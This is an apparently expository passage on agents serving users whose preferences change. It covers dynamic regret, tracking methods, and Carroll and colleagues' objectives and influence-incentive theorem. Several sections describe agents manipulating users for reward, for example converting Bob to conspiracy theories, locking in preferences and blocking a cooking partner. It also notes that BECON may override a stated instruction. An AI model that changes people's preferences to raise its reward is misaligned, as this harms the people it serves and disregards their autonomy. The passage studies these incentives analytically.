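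Steady drift is a convenient assumption, but preferences can also change suddenly or stay still. After a sudden change, an assistant with λ = 0.02 needs about 34 steps to close half the gap, while one with λ = 0.117 needs about six. When nothing is changing, the best λ is close to zero, so no single setting suits both a quiet year and the week in which Alice's test results arrive. An assistant could instead estimate the direction of drift and extrapolate, which removes the steady lag but overshoots when the drift stops. Bae built a recommender along these lines, and its ranking accuracy stayed essentially the same without the part of its training that makes successive directions of change agree.

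### Dynamic regret and variation budgets

The example above has one number to track and no planning. For agents that act over many steps, researchers usually state guarantees in terms of regret, the reward an agent misses by not following some better policy. *Static regret* compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole period. Suppose Alice wants salad for fifty days and burgers for the next fifty. An assistant that orders salad every day is right half the time, and no fixed order would do better, so its static regret is zero. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) therefore rejects static regret for changing environments.

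*Dynamic regret* compares the agent with the best policy for each period separately:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V_t^{*}-V_t^{\pi_t}\right]$$

Here t counts episodes, which may be as short as one step. V_t* is the highest expected reward possible under the reward function of episode t, and V_t^{π_t} is the expected reward of the agent's policy under the same function. The dynamic regret of the assistant that always orders salad is the total reward it loses on fifty wrong meals.

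If Alice's preferences were redrawn at random every day, no assistant could learn anything useful from yesterday. Guarantees therefore limit how much the rewards may change in total. This limit is a *variation budget*, which *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines separately for rewards and for transition probabilities. For rewards, a common version adds up the largest change in any step's rating from each episode to the next:

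$$B=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\ \max_{s,a}\ \left|R_{t+1}(s,a)-R_t(s,a)\right|$$

Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour gave one of the early guarantees for MDPs with changing rewards. They let the rewards change arbitrarily, but assumed that the transition probabilities are fixed and known to the agent, and that the agent sees the whole reward function after every step. Its static regret then grows roughly as √T. In Alice's case, the assistant would learn each evening how she would have rated every meal it could have ordered.

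Wang Chi Cheung, David Simchi-Levi and Ruihao Zhu (2020) studied a harder case, where the agent sees only the rewards of its own actions, and both rewards and transition probabilities are unknown and drift within a budget B. They assumed that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited time, and proved that dynamic regret grows at most as B^(1/4)T^(3/4). Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo (2021) lowered this to B^(1/3)T^(2/3) without requiring the agent to know B in advance. Their method runs an algorithm designed for fixed rewards and restarts it when tests detect a change. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) obtains the same rate for a related problem, in which the agent divides its attention among many processes that change even when it is not attending to them.

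Dividing B^(1/3)T^(2/3) by T gives a regret per episode of (B/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the average drift. The error in the tracking example depends on v in the same way. Regret per episode approaches zero only if B grows more slowly than T, and *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a study of web agents whose environment keeps changing, states the same condition for its own guarantee. A person meets this condition only if their average rate of change falls toward zero over time. If someone drifts at a constant rate for decades, the bound allows a loss that more data will not remove.

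*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) studies bandit problems with changing rewards, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. Less noisy rewards make the options easier to assess, but the agent still has to retry the ones it rejected, since they may have improved. An assistant that orders only salad, for example, never finds out how Alice would now rate a burger. Zhang also proves that, even without noise, no single policy can match the performance of policies told in advance how much the rewards will change, and that the gap grows with the number of rounds.

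### Recent tracking methods

*Non-stationary direct preference optimisation* adapts DPO by giving recent comparisons more weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) introduced the method and reports that it outperforms ordinary DPO in a synthetic test with drifting preferences. The paper also tests it on the language model Llama 2, again using data with artificial drift. The weighting plays the same role as λ and has the same drawback, because it discounts all old evidence equally, including evidence about preferences that haven't changed.

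*PEARL* is designed to forget selectively. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy give the example of a user who starts to prefer longer answers but still wants the same formal tone. Their system chooses among answers from several language models. A small neural network predicts how the user would rate each answer, and a matrix records how much evidence supports each kind of prediction. In the usual method, confidence only grows. PEARL lowers it when a prediction error exceeds that user's recent average, but only for the combination of features involved in the error. The larger the error, the more confidence it removes. It also tries unfamiliar answers more often with users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly.

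The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. To simulate drift, they inverted some users' ratings after the initial training, so that each of these users' favourite answer became their least favourite. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Always choosing the best answer would score 0.875.

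| Users inverted | Random choice | No updating | Updating without exploration | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

When the preferences of three quarters of the users are inverted, a system that never updates does worse than one that picks at random. When half are inverted, updating alone raises the score by 0.06, and PEARL's refinements add another 0.04. A sliding-window method, which keeps only a fixed number of recent interactions, scored at best 0.560. Without any drift, PEARL scored 0.681 and the system that updates without exploring scored 0.684, so PEARL's caution lowers its score by only 0.003.

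However, the inversion makes a user who valued accurate, helpful answers rank those same answers last, which few real people would do. Only some users are inverted, but each of them changes completely, so the test does not directly examine smaller changes, such as a user coming to want longer answers in the same tone.

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) applies tracking to summaries of product reviews. The system represents a shopper's interests as weights on ten aspects of a product, and the weights add up to 1. It picks review sentences that match the weights, a language model turns these into a summary, and the shopper rates the result. A better rating than usual raises the weights of the aspects the summary emphasised, and a worse one lowers them.

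In simulations with fixed preferences, the system's chosen sentences scored 0.398 for usefulness, compared with 0.101 for a version that never updated. In another simulation, the user's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. A version that picked sentences with some randomness followed the shift after a delay. A version that always picked the highest-scoring sentences recovered less well, because it kept showing the user sentences based on its old estimate and so learned little about anything else. The team also ran a study with 61 people, who preferred summaries tailored to a given scenario in 69.9 per cent of comparisons. This supports tailoring, but it did not test tracking, because nobody's preferences changed during the study.

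Roy and colleagues also prove a bound on dynamic regret, measured on a substitute loss built from the ratings, but they point out that it does not show how close the estimated weights are to the true ones. The bound grows with the total change in preferences multiplied by √T, because the system takes smaller steps as it gains experience. Under steady drift, that product grows faster than T, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. The tracking example shows why, since the lag v/λ keeps growing as λ shrinks.

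BECON addresses a different problem, that a person's stated preferences may be out of date. The agent receives stated weights on several goals, such as speed and energy use, and a stated limit on acceptable cost. It also infers both from its recent experience, then combines the two versions, relying more on its own estimates when it is more certain of them. Bui and Huynh tested this on simulated robots and a building's energy system, with weights that moved slightly towards randomly drawn targets at each step. BECON scored higher than the three other methods on all eight tasks with drift. Its lead was large for a simulated humanoid robot (4.45 against 3.37 for the next best) and slight for the building (7.08 against 7.03).

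The theory behind BECON assumes that recent history contains enough information to identify the current weights. It also treats an instruction as a noisy measurement that the agent may correct. This makes sense when the instruction comes from a dial someone forgot to turn, but in Alice's case the agent could refuse her the burger because her history suggests she doesn't really want one.

All the evidence that these methods can follow drift comes from drift that researchers created. Researchers use simulations because the true preference is known and they can compare the estimate with it. But they also chose how fast the preferences moved and in what pattern, and the best settings depend on both. The kidney study followed real people and found a pattern that varied from person to person.

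### When the agent moves the target

Dynamic regret compares an agent with the best policies for the reward functions that occurred. This comparison is fair when preferences drift independently of the agent, because the same reward functions would have occurred whatever it did. If the agent's actions influence the reward functions, it can have almost no regret even after changing the person for the worse.

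Bob's case shows this if each step is treated as its own episode and judged by Bob's ratings at the time. If the agent exposes him to conspiracy theories at every step, natural Bob rates the first exposure −100, when doing nothing would have earned 10, so the agent's regret is 110. Bob is then a believer who rates further exposure at 100, his highest rating for anything, so the agent's total regret is still 110 after a million steps. The variation budget is also small, because Bob's ratings changed only once, by at most 200. An agent that left him alone would have zero regret, but the difference in average regret per step approaches zero over a long run.

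Roy and colleagues prove their bound for any sequence of preferences, so it would still hold if the summaries themselves had changed what the shopper cared about. In that case, the bound would no longer be evidence that the system had served the shopper well. An assistant that lags behind a person's preferences can also hold them back by continuing to offer what they used to want.

A more suitable comparison would be with how Bob would have fared under a different policy, including how his ratings would then have developed. That requires a model of how the agent affects him, and a decision about which version of Bob should supply the ratings. It also brings a new risk, because the agent could use such a model to change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that a system maximising long-term reward has to model how users' preferences change, at least implicitly, because those changes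 affect its future reward. The transition probabilities that their Algorithm 1 estimates cover every action the agent can take, so the estimates that help it keep up with Alice also indicate which actions would change her.

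## Eight objectives for an agent whose user changes

An agent that can change the person it works for needs a rule for combining the ratings given by that person's different selves. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, or objectives. Two are their own, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, and the other six resemble rules that engineers already use or philosophers have proposed. Each objective has a sensible motivation but gives bad results in some situations.

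Three small examples show most of the differences between the objectives. In the first, the agent can either leave Bob alone or turn him into a believer in conspiracy theories. In the second, called the writer's curse, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life. In the third, a recommender can show its user ordinary news, which counts as inaction, or clickbait, which the user rates more highly at the time but which leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations.

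The table gives the best policy under each objective when Bob starts as a sceptic, Derek is ambitious but not yet a poet, and the user still trusts the recommender.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self present at each step | Influence at every step | Leave alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final | The self at the end of the run | Influence at every step | Encourage until the last step, then stop | News |
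| Initial | The self at the start | Leave alone | Encourage at every step | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The selves who would exist under inaction | Leave alone | Encourage at every step | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The self present at each step, with influence forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic | The self present now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage at every step | Clickbait for a trusting user, news for a disillusioned one |
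| Privileged | One self chosen by the designer | Leave alone (natural Bob) or influence (influenced Bob) | Encourage (ambitious Derek) or leave alone (unhappy Derek) | Clickbait (trusting user) or news (disillusioned user) |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

Carroll and colleagues also judged which of these policies are acceptable, but warned that readers may disagree. Under privileged reward, the outcome depends on which self the designer picks. Of the other seven objectives, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD gave acceptable results in all three examples, and under both the agent always chooses inaction.

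### Real-time reward

Real-time reward rates each step as the person would at that moment:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)\right]$$

The idea is that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. Alice's assistant would try to meet her March standards in March and her October standards in October.

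With three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Influencing him at every step earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because natural Bob rates only the first step and the believer rates the other two. The remaining six sequences of actions earn 10 or less. The agent therefore converts Bob and keeps him converted, because the later rewards outweigh the single penalty from his original objection.

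Carroll and colleagues describe a slightly more lifelike case, adapted from the cooking game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup takes three onions and one plate and earns 25 points. The person also gets a small extra reward for tasks they like, and doing a task makes them like it more. Someone who likes only carrying plates can get one extra point per soup, while someone who likes only carrying onions can get three. Under real-time reward, the robot has a reason to block the plates until the person gives up and starts fetching onions.

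In both cases the person's selves disagree, so any policy will disappoint one of them. Real-time reward can also go wrong when they agree. In the earlier example with ratings of 5 and 0 in one state and 25 and 20 in the other, influencing the person until the last of three steps scores 45, while inaction scores 15. But if each self rates all three steps of both policies, both selves prefer inaction, by 15 to 5 for the self with the lower ratings and by 75 to 65 for the other. Carroll and colleagues think the agent should respect the person's autonomy here, since all the selves agree.

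### The defence of real-time reward

A committed defender can accept that the agent should convert Bob. If his ratings are correct, he dislikes one step and is delighted with every step after it. Natural Bob, who has not lived that future, would then be mistaken to be horrified by it. This position is attractive to anyone who thinks a person's well-being consists of how each moment feels to them.

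However, the ratings in a DR-MDP are evaluations that a reward-learning method has inferred, including its mistakes, rather than measurements of feeling. The defence holds only if these ratings are accurate and two assumptions about how they combine are true.

One assumption is additivity, that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments. The philosopher James Griffin criticised this "totting-up" model in 1986. A life that starts badly and improves can have the same total as one that starts well and declines, but many people would not consider them equally good. This objection is fair, but it applies to all of Carroll and colleagues' objectives, not just real-time reward, because they are all built from sums of ratings.

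The other assumption is that a point from one self is worth the same as a point from another. Real-time reward depends heavily on it. Suppose influenced Bob wanted exactly the same things but used a narrower scale, giving 60 and −60 where he now gives 100 and −100. Constant influence would then earn −100 + 60 + 60 = 20, less than the 30 from inaction, so the agent would leave Bob alone. In the example with the agreeing selves, adding 20 to every rating by the lower-rating self also leaves that self's preferences unchanged, but inaction then earns 75 and the previously best policy earns 65. The agent's decision to change someone can therefore depend on how each self converts its preferences into numbers.

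Defenders sometimes reply that natural Bob should have rated his conversion far below −100. For inaction to win, his rating would have to be below −170 over three steps and below −8,900 over a hundred, although the conversion is the same in both cases. This starts the strategic escalation described earlier. If natural Bob rates the conversion −200, influenced Bob can reverse the three-step result by raising his own rating from 100 to 120.

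The case for converting Bob depends on a common scale for his ratings, which the ratings alone cannot establish. This does not prove that converting him would be wrong.

### Final reward

Final reward lets the person at the end of the run rate everything that happened:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

The person is in state θ_H after the agent's last action. People often understand their own lives better in retrospect. For example, a graduate can usually judge better than an applicant whether a degree was worth it. This is a good reason to trust hindsight that the agent did not influence.

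If the agent influences Bob at all three steps, he ends as a believer and rates the run 100 + 100 + 100 = 300. If it leaves him alone, he ends as a sceptic and rates the run 30. Under real-time reward, natural Bob's objection to the first step at least lowered the agent's total. Here the objection has no effect, because the Bob who rates the run no longer holds it. Influence scores higher even in a run of one step, by 100 to 10. Alice's assistant, which soothed her worries and left her content with fast food, also did well by this standard.

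Derek's case goes wrong in a stranger way. The agent encourages him to live as a poet until the last step and then stops. He presumably then returns to his old life and ambition, so he rates the run as someone who admires the poet's life but no longer has to live it.

### Initial reward and the writer's curse

Initial reward goes to the opposite extreme and uses the ratings of the self who was there at the start:

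$$\max_{\pi}\ V_{\theta_0}(\pi)$$

As before, V_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, as judged by a person in state θ. Here θ is θ₀, the person's state when the agent first encounters them.

An agent cannot raise its score by winning over the judge if the judge is the person's self from before the agent began to act. The agent may still have reason to influence the person, but in Bob's case it does not. Natural Bob values inaction at 30 and constant influence at −300, so the agent leaves him alone.

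An agent that maximises initial reward motivates ambitious Derek to become a poet and keeps encouraging him, because ambitious Derek rates the poet's life highly at every step, including steps at which he would hate it. The life changes him into unhappy Derek, who rates it −10 at every step. The agent gains nothing from this change in his preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he asked for. Making unhappy Derek's rating even lower would not alter the agent's decision, so maximising initial reward can do arbitrarily badly by the standards of the person living with the result.

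Carroll and colleagues give a second example of this, which they admit is less plausible. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, and he rates this −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If an assistant frightens him about dehydration, he will aim for three units and drink two. His original self rates drinking two units 0, a perfect score, so frightening him is the best policy under initial reward. But the frightened Charlie wants three units and worries about getting them, and he rates his situation −5.

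The writer's curse comes from a passage in which Parfit recalls that between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to be one. He did stop, though he never came to think poetry less worthwhile. Parfit asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and expects most people to find it hard to believe that it does. Carroll and colleagues added the assistant and the unhappiness; Parfit does not say that he would have been unhappy as a poet.

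In the same discussion, Parfit offers a partial defence of the initial self. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that if the young man thinks those later values worthless, it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present values. Natural Bob could say the same about the believer he might become. But Parfit's argument gives priority to the values a person holds when they act, so its support for the initial self weakens as soon as that person changes their mind, and it doesn't justify an assistant that still obeys ambitious Derek ten years later.

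### Reward lock-in

Initial reward can also keep people as they are. Suppose Bob is already a believer when the agent starts work. Influenced Bob values constant influence at 300 and inaction at −300, so the agent keeps feeding him conspiracy theories. If he has a small chance of losing faith on his own, the agent will pull him back each time he does, whatever he then says he wants. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, keeping a person in a cognitive state that they would otherwise have left. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", the fear that advanced AI could freeze a whole society's values.

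A therapy chatbot could do the same to someone who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the first session. If it serves the preferences the person has that day, it will encourage those patterns, though the person might have come to question them on their own.

In the cooking game, a robot can lock in a person's preference by preventing the experience that would change it. The person starts out liking only plates. They wander to the far side of the kitchen, find nothing to do there, and could carry an onion back to a pot with almost no extra effort, which would raise the team's score. But handling one onion would move them halfway towards preferring onions, and they would then want to divide up the work differently and deliver fewer plates. A robot that serves the original preference therefore has a reason to block them.

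Sometimes people want to be held to their earlier wishes. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, and an assistant that follows initial reward will refuse them. Someone giving up cigarettes might want the same. But initial reward does not distinguish a deliberate commitment from whatever the person happened to think when the agent started.

### Natural shifts and privileged reward

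*Natural shifts reward* is an attempt to avoid lock-in without letting the agent choose its own judge. It rates each step by the selves the person would have had at that time if the agent had always done nothing:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here π_noop is the inaction policy, and the probabilities act as weights. Suppose worried Alice has a 15 per cent chance of losing her worries each month without her assistant's influence, and that once lost they never return. Worried Alice then has 85 per cent of the weight after one month and 72 per cent after two, whatever the assistant has actually done to her.

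Left alone, sceptical Bob stays a sceptic, so natural Bob rates all three steps and the agent does nothing, which scores 30. The result differs from initial reward when Bob starts as a believer. Under inaction, he would be a believer at the first step and a sceptic at the next two. The agent therefore does best by showing him one more conspiracy theory and then stopping, which earns 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, whereas under initial reward it would keep showing them.

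This does not help Derek. He would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so ambitious Derek's ratings apply throughout and the assistant still makes him a poet. Natural shifts reward also gives an agent no credit for an improvement the person could have reached only with the agent's help. A tutor might bring a pupil who hates algebra to love it, but the result would be rated entirely by the preferences of a pupil who still hates it. The preferences someone would have developed without the agent may also be poor, for example if a snack company's advertising shaped them.

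*Privileged reward* leaves the choice of judge to the designer, who picks one cognitive state θ* and uses its ratings throughout:

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_{\theta^*}(\pi)$$

The agent leaves Bob alone and scores 30 if the designer picks natural Bob, but converts him and scores 300 if the designer picks influenced Bob. This objective should appeal to someone who is confident about which self is right. The chosen self doesn't have to be one Bob could become. It could be Firth's ideal observer, though it may be impossible to find out what such an observer would say.

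Choosing which self's ratings to use is difficult, especially for a system that will face situations its designers never thought about. The agent also acts on the chosen self's ratings without doing anything to preserve that self. A designer may well be right that ambitious Derek is the true Derek, but an agent built on that choice will still turn him into someone else.

### Taking away the reason to influence

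Two further objectives keep the ratings of the present self but try to stop the agent from profiting by changing them. *Myopic reward* makes the agent choose each action for its immediate rating alone:

$$\max_{a_t}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]\quad\text{at each step } t$$

The agent converted Bob for the approval it could expect from him afterwards. A myopic agent ignores everything after the current step, so at each of the three steps it compares the reward of 10 that natural Bob assigns to inaction with the −100 he assigns to influence, and does nothing.

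But Bob is safe only because he objects to influence immediately. If he starts as a believer, the agent compares rewards of 100 and −100 and keeps him a believer. Ambitious Derek likes being encouraged in the moment, so a myopic agent encourages him into a life he will dislike. The user who trusts the recommender gets clickbait for a similar reason. Myopia prevents influence whose reward comes later, but not influence that the person welcomes immediately. It also rules out useful planning, such as recommending a dull exercise today to ease someone's back pain next month.

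*Constrained real-time reward* prohibits influence outright. It maximises real-time reward, but only over policies that leave the person's development as it would have been under inaction:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[U_{\mathrm{RT}}\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi)=\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

U_RT is the real-time total of a run, and ξ^θ is the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. In Bob's case, the best permitted policy is inaction, which has a value of 30. Derek doesn't change, and the recommender shows him news.

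The condition is too strict because it is an equality. If Alice has a 15 per cent chance of losing her health worries this month, an assistant whose conversation raises that to 16 per cent breaks the rule, just as one that deliberately sets out to change her would. Almost anything a tutor or therapist does would break it too, since their job is to change people. An agent could still do jobs that leave its user's mind exactly as it would have been, but it is hard to think of many for a system that talks to people. Carroll and colleagues found that inaction was the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

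### ParetoUD

Their other proposal permits influence, but only when every version of the person would accept the agent's policy. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if

$$V_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every } \theta\in\Theta$$

This objective requires that no reachable self think the agent's policy worse than having no agent. Carroll and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a deal meets the "participation constraint" if none of the parties would rather walk away. The objective also extends a test for nudges by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who asks whether the person would approve of the nudge both before and after it.

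Inaction always satisfies this condition, so the condition alone never requires the agent to act. Carroll and colleagues therefore add *Pareto efficiency*. Among the unambiguously desirable policies, the agent must choose one that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another. ParetoUD combines the two requirements.

Each self compares only its own totals, so it doesn't matter whether influenced Bob's ratings are in the hundreds or the tens. Initial, myopic and privileged reward share this advantage, since they never compare one self's ratings with another's. Real-time and natural shifts reward add up ratings from different selves, and under final reward the agent picks whichever final self will give the highest total.

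ParetoUD allows the agent to act in the example of Taylor's career choice. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. In a single step, the agent can either persuade Taylor to take up one of these careers or do nothing. Persuasion produces a self who prefers the chosen career, but all three possible selves rank staying stuck last. The ratings below are illustrative, but they follow the rankings in the example.

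| Taylor's self | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The case is normatively ambiguous, because the cook's only optimal policy differs from the teacher's. Yet both careers are unambiguously desirable, since every entry in their columns is above 0. Both are also Pareto efficient, because switching from one to the other leaves either the cook or the teacher 5 points worse off. Inaction is not Pareto efficient, because all three selves would do better with either career.

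Carroll and colleagues show that one can also write ParetoUD as a single quantity to maximise:

$$\mathrm{PE}(\pi)+\sum_{\theta}\mathbb{1}\left[V_\theta(\pi)\ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\right]$$

PE(π) is 1 if the policy is Pareto efficient and 0 otherwise, and the sum is the number of selves who accept the policy. Either career scores 1 + 3 = 4 for Taylor, while inaction scores 0 + 3 = 3.

ParetoUD does not determine which career the assistant should choose, and breaking the tie at random would leave who Taylor becomes to chance. Carroll and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from social choice theory to share the gains fairly among the selves. Many such rules would require the selves' ratings to be on a common scale, which would lose much of the advantage ParetoUD has from avoiding comparisons. The example is also easy, because initial and real-time reward lead to the same two options.

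### A veto for every self

ParetoUD lets every reachable self veto any policy it rates below inaction, and usually at least one self does. Natural Bob gets 30 from inaction and less from any other policy, so he will accept only inaction. Whenever inaction is the single best policy for even one reachable self, the agent must do nothing. It therefore leaves the delirious patient untreated, because his feverish self rates treatment far below being left alone.

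Selves that only manipulation could produce also get a veto. Suppose Taylor's assistant could persuade Taylor that no job is worth having. Taylor's three existing selves rate that talk −100. The self it would create rates the talk 20, staying stuck 10 and either career 0. This new self vetoes both careers, and the others veto the talk. No random mixture of the options avoids a veto either, so the assistant can only do nothing. The assistant was never going to give the talk, and the Taylor who despises work will never exist, but the mere possibility of that self keeps Taylor stuck. Nobody could have asked that self for its ratings, so its veto would also rest on a guess.

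A designer could get rid of the unwanted self by making the assistant unable to produce it. That is feasible if the assistant has a short list of possible actions, but a chatbot can write almost anything. The alternative is to ignore selves that result from manipulation. But Carroll and colleagues proposed ParetoUD partly so that nobody would have to specify which influence is legitimate, and a designer would have to specify that to decide which selves to ignore.

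Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations, and argue that it needs a further account of how to evaluate preference change. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative, but reply that if no action is unambiguously good, perhaps the designers should ask whether to build the system at all. This reply is reasonable if all the system can do is turn people into conspiracy theorists, but it is a poor one for a medical assistant, because the patient would still be delirious if the assistant were never built.

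Although the veto is strict, it can still allow influence that many people would object to. Charlie could become any of three selves, who want two, three or four units of water a day. All three would rather he drank two than one, so frightening him into drinking more is unambiguously desirable. Carroll and colleagues list this policy for ParetoUD and mark it as hard to assess. The penalty for worrying depends on which Charlie is doing the rating and not on how much he drinks, so it cancels out when any one self compares the two policies. As a result, no self's veto reflects his change from contented to anxious. To count his anxiety against the extra water, a designer would have to compare frightened Charlie's −5 with the −1 he gave before, and ParetoUD does not compare ratings between selves.

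## When it pays an agent to change the person, and the role of the planning horizon

Under real-time reward, an agent that adds up reward over three steps converts Bob, but one that adds it up over two steps leaves him alone. Over two steps, converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0, while inaction earns 20. To study how influence depends on the planning horizon, Carroll and colleagues first had to define influence.

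### Influence and influence incentives

They measure influence against what would have happened without the agent. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over ξ^θ, the person's sequence of cognitive states, when the agent always does nothing:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

It is a distribution because people also change by chance. Worried Alice, with her 15 per cent chance of losing her worries each month, might lose them in the first month, the fifth or never. A policy π *influences* the person's reward function if it alters any of these probabilities:

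$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi)\ \ne\ \mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective has an *influence incentive* if this holds for every policy that is optimal under it. Real-time reward therefore has an influence incentive in Bob's case with three steps but not with two.

Under this definition, an agent has no incentive to change the person if inaction ties for the best policy, although training could still produce an equally good policy that changes the person. The definition also describes perfect optimisers, and a trained system may fall well short of one. It also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones.

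The formal version ends the sequence at θ_{H−1}, the person's state when the agent takes its last action, but the paper's examples also include θ_H, the state which that action produces. Without θ_H, an agent with a horizon of one step could never count as influencing anyone.

### Why side effects count

Everitt and colleagues use a narrower idea, the *instrumental goal*. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. They look for such goals with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and special symbols for the agent's decisions and rewards. Changing Alice's preferences can be an instrumental goal only if a chain of arrows leads from a decision, through her preferences, to a reward. Since an arrow means only that one thing may affect another, a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal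 but cannot prove that one exists.

An agent that optimizes initial reward gains nothing from Derek's later unhappiness, so causing it is not an instrumental goal. Initial reward still has an influence incentive under the definition used by Carroll and colleagues, because every optimal policy turns him into unhappy Derek.

They also give a more extreme example, an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. The person plays no part in this objective, but it still has an influence incentive if random behaviour happens to change people. This stretches the word "incentive", and they acknowledge that most earlier work would call such influence an accidental side effect.

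Supporters of the narrower definition argue that side effects tend to do less harm, because the agent gains nothing by making them larger. In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt formalised this assumption as a condition called stability, but their simulated recommender did not appear to meet it. Carroll and colleagues therefore chose the broader definition.

The difference matters when a designer chooses a remedy. If an agent benefits from changing someone, the designer can try to train it in a way that leaves that benefit out of account. This would not help Derek, whose unhappiness follows from the poet's life itself. The broad definition covers both problems but does not distinguish them, so a designer who finds an influence incentive still has to work out why it exists.

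### Systems that must always show something

A delivery robot can take no action by standing still, but a recommender has to show something, and a chatbot may affect a person even by not answering their question.

Researchers who study whether social media platforms amplify certain posts face the same difficulty. They usually compare a platform's ranking with a feed that shows the newest posts first, but sometimes with a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. Each comparison measures something different. For example, a newest-first feed favours accounts that post constantly, and a comparison with no platform counts everything the site does as the agent's effect.

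The choice of baseline can reverse the result. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because they expect a recommender based on upvotes to show it by default, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. With news as the baseline, an agent that looks one step ahead has an influence incentive, because it shows clickbait and the user becomes disillusioned. If clickbait were the baseline, the same agent would have no such incentive, and a far-sighted agent that showed news and kept the user's trust would be influencing the user instead. A claim that a recommender has no influence incentive therefore means little without a stated baseline.

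The baseline can be an active policy. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that refer to a fixed "safe" policy, which should affect the learned reward function as little as possible. In their grid example, an agent following the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. The user corrects a mistaken reward function, which would not happen if the agent never moved.

Carroll and colleagues keep the inaction policy as a theoretical tool and advise more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. This advice is sensible, but it leaves chatbot developers without a way to measure influence.

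### A lasting gain outweighs a one-off cost

Bob's conversion lowers the agent's reward at first and raises it later. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for what they call *2-reward* DR-MDPs. In these models, the person has only two cognitive states, an original one and a new one, and nothing happens by chance. The person changes only if the agent takes a particular action in a particular world state that the agent can reach, and the change is permanent.

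The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step when the agent follows policy π for ever, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ:

$$\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Let s′ be the state of the world just after the agent has changed the person. Real-time reward has an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon if, for some policy π and some ε > 0,

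$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_{\text{new}})-\max_{\pi'}\ \bar r(\pi',s_0,\theta_{\text{original}})>\varepsilon$$

The maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the person. If the agent can get more reward per step from the changed person than it could ever get from the original one, then changing the person is optimal once the horizon is long enough.

The proof uses an agent that reaches the point of influence as fast as it can, changes the person and then follows π. Reaching that point takes a fixed number of steps, and the reward lost on the way is also fixed. Averaged over a longer and longer run, this loss goes to zero, so the agent's long-run average reward equals that of π. That average is more than ε above the average of every policy that leaves the person alone. Over a long enough run of h steps, the agent's lead in total reward over such a policy is more than εh. Because the model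 is finite, there are only finitely many such policies, so one horizon is long enough for the agent to beat them all.

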